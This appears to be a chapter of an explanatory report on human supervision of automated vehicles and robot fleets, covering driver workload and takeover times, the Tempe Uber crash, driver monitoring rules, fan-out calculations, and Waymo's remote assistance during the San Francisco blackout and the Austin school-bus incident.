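The two reviews covered different kinds of automation, though the distinction is not sharp because de Winter and colleagues included any system that both steered and controlled speed. Drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road no longer do most of the work of driving. Level 2 drivers supervise the system instead of steering and using the pedals, and watching an unfamiliar system for mistakes may take as much effort as the automation saves.

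Vasta and Biondi suggest another explanation, called self-regulation. When driving becomes too easy, people look around or pick up a phone to relieve their boredom, much as they turn off the radio when driving becomes difficult. So partial automation may reduce the work of driving while the driver's total workload stays the same, because drivers take on other activities.

In five studies, drivers did a side task in both manual and partially automated driving, and they rated manual driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations. In the 12 studies without a side task, the difference was only 0.06. People may notice the relief from automation mainly when they have other work to do.

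Drivers may look away because they are bored, because they trust the car too much, or because they have the opportunity to look at something more interesting. In two studies, drivers with more experience of partial automation did more side tasks while using it, which could reflect either boredom or overtrust. An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring boredom before drivers look away and checking whether their workload rises afterwards.

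### When the measures disagree

Average workload also depends on how researchers measure it. The table gives Vasta and Biondi's results for partial automation by type of measure.

| Measure | What researchers record | Which kind of driving seemed more demanding | Why the result is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Drivers' own ratings, usually on NASA-TLX | Manual, by 0.23 (not significant) | Ratings depend on memory and on what else drivers were doing |
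| Reaction tests | How quickly and accurately drivers respond to signals | Partially automated, by 0.13 (significant) | Boredom can slow responses as well as overload |
| Physiology | Signals from the heart, skin, eyes and brain | Partially automated, by 0.03 (not significant) | Stress, tiredness and movement can change the same signals |

These are standard deviations, so the differences are small. Nearly all the reaction results came from the detection response task, in which the driver responds as quickly as possible to a light, sound or vibration that occurs every three to five seconds. A slow response could indicate too much work or too little. Researchers usually assume it means driving has used up the driver's attention, but a driver who has almost fallen asleep also responds slowly.

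Measures of workload can disagree even for the same people. Stapel and colleagues studied 16 drivers on real roads. The drivers reacted more slowly with partial automation, which suggested a higher workload, but only those who already had experience with such systems rated their workload as lower. Heart rates did not differ with and without it.

Brain signals can also contradict people's ratings of their workload. In a simulator experiment, 20 participants rated manual driving as more mentally demanding than partial automation. Yet their brains responded more strongly to occasional odd sounds during manual driving, and researchers usually interpret a stronger response as a sign of more spare attention. Automation may have made the drive feel easier while also making people less alert.

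Heart rate is particularly easy to misread because it tends to fall as people get used to an experiment. In one study that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, it averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving and 75.6 with high automation. Every participant had driven manually first and used high automation last, so some of the fall may have come from getting used to the experiment rather than from the automation.

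The length of the drive can also affect whether automation reduces workload. In an experiment by Saxby and colleagues, people gave manual and automated driving similar workload ratings after 10 and 30 minutes, but rated manual driving as more demanding after 50 minutes. In three other studies, drivers' reaction times increased faster with partial automation than with manual driving, possibly because supervising the car was tiring or because the drivers were losing interest. Researchers who use a reaction test should therefore also ask drivers how sleepy they are and record where they look.

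## Can a driver take back control in time?

A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated car, and a Level 2 car may not issue a takeover request.

### The steps of a takeover

Imagine that a Level 3 car is driving along a motorway while its driver reads a message on a phone. The car beeps because the lane markings end ahead. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
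3. work out what is happening, including what nearby cars are doing
4. put down the phone and move hands and feet to the controls
5. choose what to do, such as braking or changing lanes
6. do it

These steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the driving position than to notice and understand the request.

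*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first intervention. Many experimenters count an intervention once the driver turns the wheel two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without understanding the scene. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes safely after three.

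Researchers also judge a takeover by how close the car came to a collision and how sharply the driver braked or steered. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulator research has also found delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automated driving. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers reacted to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the automation than when they drove by hand.

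### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times reported for different groups and conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The shortest average was 0.69 seconds, and the longest was nearly 20 seconds, in an experiment where the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

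At 110 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 67 metres to stop.

The pooled mean is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Individual times vary more than group averages do, and the groups with longer averages also had a wider spread. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, so they somewhat understate the problem.

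Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance matters. Their baseline is an urgent situation, usually with eight seconds or less before a collision, in a car at Level 3 or above. The car gives an audible request to take over while the driver is looking at something they are not holding, and no other traffic affects the decision. Every other row in the table changes one of these conditions.

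| Situation | Estimated takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 66 m |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 83 m |
| The car gives no audible request | 2.66 s | 81 m |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s | 55 m |
| The driver is not doing a visual task | 1.95 s | 60 m |
| The driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s | 79 m |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s | 84 m |
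| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s | 105 m |

Experiments that compared conditions directly found larger effects for some of these factors. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a few studies made that comparison. Age made no consistent difference.

Practice made people about a second faster the next time they took over. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so their results may underestimate how long a driver needs on a real road, where the first emergency may come after months of uneventful trips.

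The effect of urgency shows that takeover time partly reflects how long drivers choose to take. When they have time, they check the mirrors and settle into their seat before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should concentrate on giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards further ahead, rather than on making them respond faster. One earlier review they discuss concluded that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds seemed adequate. They warn that their own data cannot show how much time is safe.

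### Drivers who look but do not act

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how drivers respond when no takeover request alerts them that they must act. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a car that followed another vehicle almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

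Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. All 76 had received instructions about the car's limitations and their duty to intervene, and 60 had attended a class on the subject about a week earlier.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos to find where drivers' responses failed. It compared 46 drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the object with 26 who said they had not. Both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, when they glimpsed it from a bend. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and none braked.

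Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the object but did not conclude that they had to avoid it themselves. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers. Two experimenters also sat in the back seat and the object ahead was soft, and some drivers may have assumed that hitting it would do no harm. The crash rate on a real road could be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that looking at a hazard with both hands on the wheel does not guarantee a response.

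Drivers are sometimes right to wait for the car to act. In *Do you trust me?*, participants rode for a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself. When a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved to avoid it, most of them did not intervene, and they did not need to. But a driver has very little time to tell a car that is about to swerve from one that has not detected the hazard.

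### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

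| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
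| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |
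| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it treated a person steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects.

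The safety driver's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The car had a tablet that displayed the route and let her record unusual events. She told investigators that she had been using it just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

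Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. To stop completely, the driver would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site. The average takeover time in the Level 2 experiments pooled by Zhang and colleagues was longer, at 2.14 seconds. But a driver who braked slightly too late to stop would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed or given her time to get clear.

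The alert came far too late to help, because a driver needs a couple of seconds to respond even to a good takeover request, and the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A Level 3 car can warn its driver in time only if it detects early that it cannot handle a situation.

Several decisions by Uber had left the driver as the only remaining safeguard:

- The company switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three.
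- Its engineers made the system wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. They did not alert the driver when this second began. If a crash then seemed unavoidable, the system would slow gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.
- In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew from two people to one. The tablet, then new, had made it easier to record events, so managers decided that the driver could do this as well as watch the road. Fortune (2019) reports that a competitor, Cruise, used two.
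- Supervisors seldom checked the video from the camera that faced the driver. In less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

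The driver's behaviour was predictable, so the blame is not hers alone. The investigators call it "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system too little when it seldom fails. Choosing to watch a television programme is worse than letting one's attention drift, but Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones and had good reason to expect such behaviour. Uber later returned to two-person crews, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay.

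### Monitoring the driver

After the crash, Uber also installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Ordinary cars use simpler systems. Some measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is cheap but doesn't show where the driver is looking. Others use a camera, often infrared so that it works at night, to follow the driver's eyes or head. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* also mentions heart-rate monitors and systems that detect drowsiness from steering patterns.

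If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually gives a visual warning, then adds a sound, and may then slow down or switch off the automation. Drivers interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described being locked out of the automation after forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. Others had accidentally switched the automation off while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel.

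Reminders change where drivers look. In an earlier experiment without reminders, Victor and colleagues found that 11 of 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the next experiment, with reminders, none of the 16 drivers looked away for that long. They had also received fuller instructions, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement. Five of the 16 still hit the rubbish bag.

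Monitoring may be more useful for identifying drivers at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the 76 drivers, in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to the reminders and an unusually fixed stare straight ahead were also warning signs. A car could respond to such signs by handing back the steering well before any emergency, but none of these experiments tested whether that would prevent crashes.

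The kind of hazard also matters. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which a car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers were more likely to correct the drift if the system had made them put their hands on the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. Having hands on the wheel may help when the car steers wrongly, because the driver can feel the movement, but may do little when the car fails to avoid something.

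### Rules and investigations

European rules on Level 2 systems long focused on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. In 2021, Pipkorn and colleagues reported that these rules required a car to show a warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and add a sound after 30, while most US states had no specific ban on hands-off driving. United Nations Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, also requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road.

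United Nations Regulation 157 has covered Level 3 driving on motorways since 2021. It first applied to speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has applied up to 130 km/h. The regulation normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 feature in Germany in 2022.

In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. It found that inattention and overreliance on Level 2 automation helped cause crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it urged six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged.

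The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls, investigated Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot. Tesla then recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and strengthened the warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA began examining whether that remedy was adequate. In October 2025, it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars had broken traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, a feature that required driver supervision despite its name.

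### Should people supervise a car that seldom fails?

The case for human supervision is that drivers catch many failures. On the test track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle even though the car did nothing. Experimental cars must also be tested in real traffic eventually, and doing so is safer with a person who catches most of their mistakes than with no supervisor.

People get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, which is an argument against relying on a driver to take over. The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring automation and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". A manufacturer may also be tempted to treat the driver as a reliable safeguard and leave out others, as Uber did.

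Better automation makes a supervised car safer only if it cuts failures by a larger factor than it raises the share that the driver misses. Suppose a mediocre system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and its wary driver catches 95% of these mistakes. One then gets through every 20,000 hours. Suppose a better system makes a mistake once in 5,000 hours, but its driver catches only 72%, the share of drivers who avoided the obstacle on the test track. One then gets through about every 18,000 hours, so the better system is slightly more dangerous. If it made a mistake only once in 10,000 hours, one would get through about every 36,000 hours, and it would be safer than the mediocre system. These failure rates are invented, and the experiments do not show how quickly drivers' performance declines as a system improves.

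Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not depend on its driver to prevent a crash, or make it unmistakable to the driver that they are still driving. The first option requires a car that can brake or stop safely even if nobody responds. The second could mean a system that requires the driver to steer regularly, which gives up some of the comfort people buy automation for. In another design, the person drives and the automation takes over only when a camera detects that the driver is distracted. This leaves the monitoring to the computer and keeps the driver's skills in use.

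## How many machines can one person look after?

A driver using a Level 2 feature supervises one car and can never look away for long. Companies that run driverless taxis or drone fleets want each person to look after many machines, which is possible only if each machine can go without attention most of the time.

### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot each time. Their example is a robot that drives in the direction a person gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it usually drives before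 stopping.

The robot takes all of the person's attention during the interaction time and none during the neglect time. Its share of the person's attention is therefore the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a robot works alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can look after 10 such robots, a fan-out of 10. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

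Going by the formula, designers should make robots more independent or easier to instruct, but improving one quantity can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the person gains nothing. Neglect time alone can also be misleading, because halving the speed of the robot among the trees would roughly double its neglect time without getting it to its target any sooner.

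### Why real capacity is smaller

The formula assumes ideal conditions in which the person attends to one robot after another, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out. In practice, interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide it into four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one to help
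- working out what that robot was doing and what has gone wrong
- deciding what it should do
- giving the command

A person looking after more robots has more checking to do and has to rebuild situation awareness when switching from one robot to the next. If this extra work raises the one minute of help in the example to 90 seconds, fan-out falls from 10 to 7.

Trust also affects capacity. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots to run until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave them alone. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. A person who trusts robots too little can therefore look after fewer of them than the robots' abilities would allow.

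*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task stopped improving much beyond about eight robots. Estimates for newer machines can be similar. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, reports that each drone in pilot tests needed attention about every 263 seconds. A manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the drone's situation. If every intervention took that long, one person could look after about seven drones.

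Even an accurate fan-out is too high a target, because it leaves the person no spare time. Requests for help do not arrive at neat intervals, so some robots have to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If one person is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, the average wait is the average length of a request multiplied by *b* / (1 − *b*). For requests that take one minute on average, this gives:

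| Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 80% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |

The model overestimates the wait for a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting cannot make another request. But it shows why an operator who is busy 95% of the time is much less useful than one who is busy 80% of the time. Long waits can also occur when average demand is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

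### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, uses remote assistance, in which human agents at a distance answer queries sent by a car or suggest what it should do, but don't steer it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent.

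The agents can cover so many cars because the agents do not watch them. A car sends a request when it is uncertain, and any available agent with the right training answers, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool. This removes most of the checking and choosing that Olsen and Wood describe, but it relies on the car to detect when it needs help.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often cars request help, which Waymo does not disclose. As an invented example, suppose each car makes one 30-second request an hour. The fan-out is then 120, and 3,000 cars keep 25 agents busy. If each car makes a request every ten minutes, the fan-out falls to 20 and the fleet needs 150 agents. Seventy agents working without a break could handle at most about one request per car every 21 minutes.

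A large pool of agents copes well with random variation in demand, because a busy moment for one car usually coincides with a quiet one for another. In the standard model of a shared queue, 70 agents who are busy 86% of the time can answer 30-second requests after an average wait of less than a second. With a single agent who is equally busy, the average wait would be about three minutes. But the calculation assumes that cars get into difficulty independently.

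The ratio of 43 to one is also only a rough guide to workload, because some of the cars are parked or charging and the 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about driverless cars, reported that the company's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October 2026. With 70 agents, each would cover 57 to 64 cars, but Waymo may have hired more. McNamara wrote that software improvements had cut requests per mile, so staffing need not grow as fast as mileage. However, expansion also brings unfamiliar conditions. The Star's *Waymo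 is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes and stayed there.

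Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, attributes the problem to a backlog of requests. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that agents could not keep up.

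The fan-out formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800 cars are in the blackout and each drives for two minutes before it needs another 30-second confirmation. The fan-out is 5, so the cars need 160 agents. Even if all 70 agents worldwide dealt with nothing else, each car would wait more than three minutes for every answer. Pooling the agents does not help much, because the blackout makes all the cars need confirmations at the same time.

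The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 of Waymo's cars stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which city officials counted from Waymo's data. Wang's description is more plausible, since Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, and one car could stall several times.

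The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had moved two more by hand (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

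Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. The company says it suspended service as the outage continued and officials urged people to stay off the roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

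Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected their agents' advice. He also suspected that companies sort and assign requests poorly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would. Photographs showed Waymo's cars blocking one another. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival may achieve little, because an agent first has to free the car at the front. Smith also says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it stops in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not stop.

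Waymo said it was giving all its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems, more training for hotline staff, and better ways to add staff during major incidents. They would not say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff the company had hired.

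Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring. In the example, if the cars could cross nine out of ten dark junctions without asking, each would need confirmation only every 20 minutes, and about 20 agents could do the work of 160. However, an agent might have caught a mistake at one of the junctions where the car no longer asks. A fix for dark traffic lights would also not help with the requests caused by an earthquake or a flood. Myrna Melgar, one of the city supervisors at the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

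California had already passed a law requiring operators of driverless cars, by 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds. The law does not limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how their remote staff worked. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, summarises the replies. The delays in the table are one-way signal times between the car and the agent.

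| Company | May remote staff drive the vehicle? | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 16 km/h, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, with one unused exception | 150 for agents in the US, 250 for those abroad |
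| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, for example to move it out of danger. Waymo's exception is a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at about 3 km/h. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Markey's office argues that long delays could give staff an outdated view of the road, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in that time. The delay matters much less when an agent is answering a question and the car controls its own brakes than when someone is steering remotely, especially as the agent takes several seconds to look at the scene and reply. In San Francisco, the queue delayed answers by minutes, far longer than the 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's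 American and overseas agents.

The companies also said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

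None of the seven companies would say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Several called such figures commercially sensitive, and Waymo also withheld its rules on how many vehicles an operator may cover. May Mobility added that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by a single number, but it does not justify withholding the figures. Without knowing how often requests come in and how long they typically last, outsiders cannot tell whether 43 cars per agent leaves plenty of spare capacity or almost none. Motional disclosed only how the reasons for its remote sessions had changed, with unusual stationary obstacles falling from about 90% of sessions in 2022 to about 6% by 2026.

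The letters describe some of the ways companies manage workload. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or makes fewer taxis available. Koopman criticized Waymo for not reducing demand in this way soon enough. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Nobody has shown which arrangement is better for people who spend much of a shift waiting for the next request.

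Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### One person and a hundred robots

The fan-out formula assumes that a person deals with each robot separately. If one command can direct 20 robots, the interaction time per robot is much shorter. The US military research agency DARPA explored this in its OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns.

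*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Its swarms included up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles. A single commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model, and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software then picked suitable robots nearby and sent them instructions. Drones with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. In an account published by Oregon State University, Julie Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

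Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 3.2%. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task, even though a commander in virtual reality presumably relies heavily on sight. The noise meter malfunctioned during every recorded shift, and some shifts had no voice data. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system over four years. A soldier with a few weeks' training might find the job much harder.

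The trials show that one person can give orders to more than a hundred robots, but that person relied on other team members to watch for safety hazards, replace batteries and look after the hardware. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles, with a commander who planned the mission and a separate operator who directed the robots.

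The number of robots still matters when one person commands them as a group. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more of a swarm's robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Group commands are also less useful when robots need different instructions. A commander can send 20 drones to survey a building with a single order, but someone helping 20 taxis that are stuck for different reasons has to deal with each taxi separately.

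### Operators who work apart

When one person cannot look after all the machines, a team can add another operator, but the operators then have to spend time and attention coordinating with each other. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) measured this coordination effort with eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person steered a drone that could detect radiation, and the other steered a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find a radiation source, shut it off and bring a rescue dummy to safety.

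Each pair worked in three set-ups. With the shared display, both people saw the cameras of both robots and the plant's own cameras. With separate displays, each saw only their own robot's camera.

| Set-up | Time to finish | Collisions per trial | Correct answers about the situation | NASA-TLX workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, shared display | 293 s | 0.9 | 91% | 38 |
| Apart, shared display | 352 s | 3.0 | 80% | 58 |
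| Together, separate displays | 385 s | 3.3 | 69% | 42 |

Working apart raised pairs' workload by about half, even though both partners saw the same display. They also spoke more, using 250 words per trial instead of 158, perhaps because they couldn't see where their partner was looking or pointing. Separate displays made pairs slower and less aware of the situation, but did not significantly raise their workload when they sat together.

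The participants were students working with simulated robots, and each steered only one, so the experiment does not show how many robots a team can manage. It also did not test people who work apart with separate displays, which might be the hardest arrangement. These gaps matter little for most of Waymo's requests, because a single agent can answer a car without consulting anyone. They matter more when several cars block one another, because agents in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines might each be advising a car that cannot move until a colleague has dealt with another car.

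## What should machines and people tell each other?

Remote assistance depends on the car sending a useful question and a person answering it correctly. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car received a wrong answer about a school bus and drove past the bus while children were getting on.

### The Austin school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus that had stopped on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car stopped, as Texas law requires. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop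 arms and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The question combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would have given the car two answers to compare with its own camera images. The question also left out what the car would do next. An agent who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus full of children might have looked longer. "Should I stay stopped?" would have made the consequence of the answer clear, but it would also have given the agent more of the driving decision, and Waymo insists that its agents only advise.

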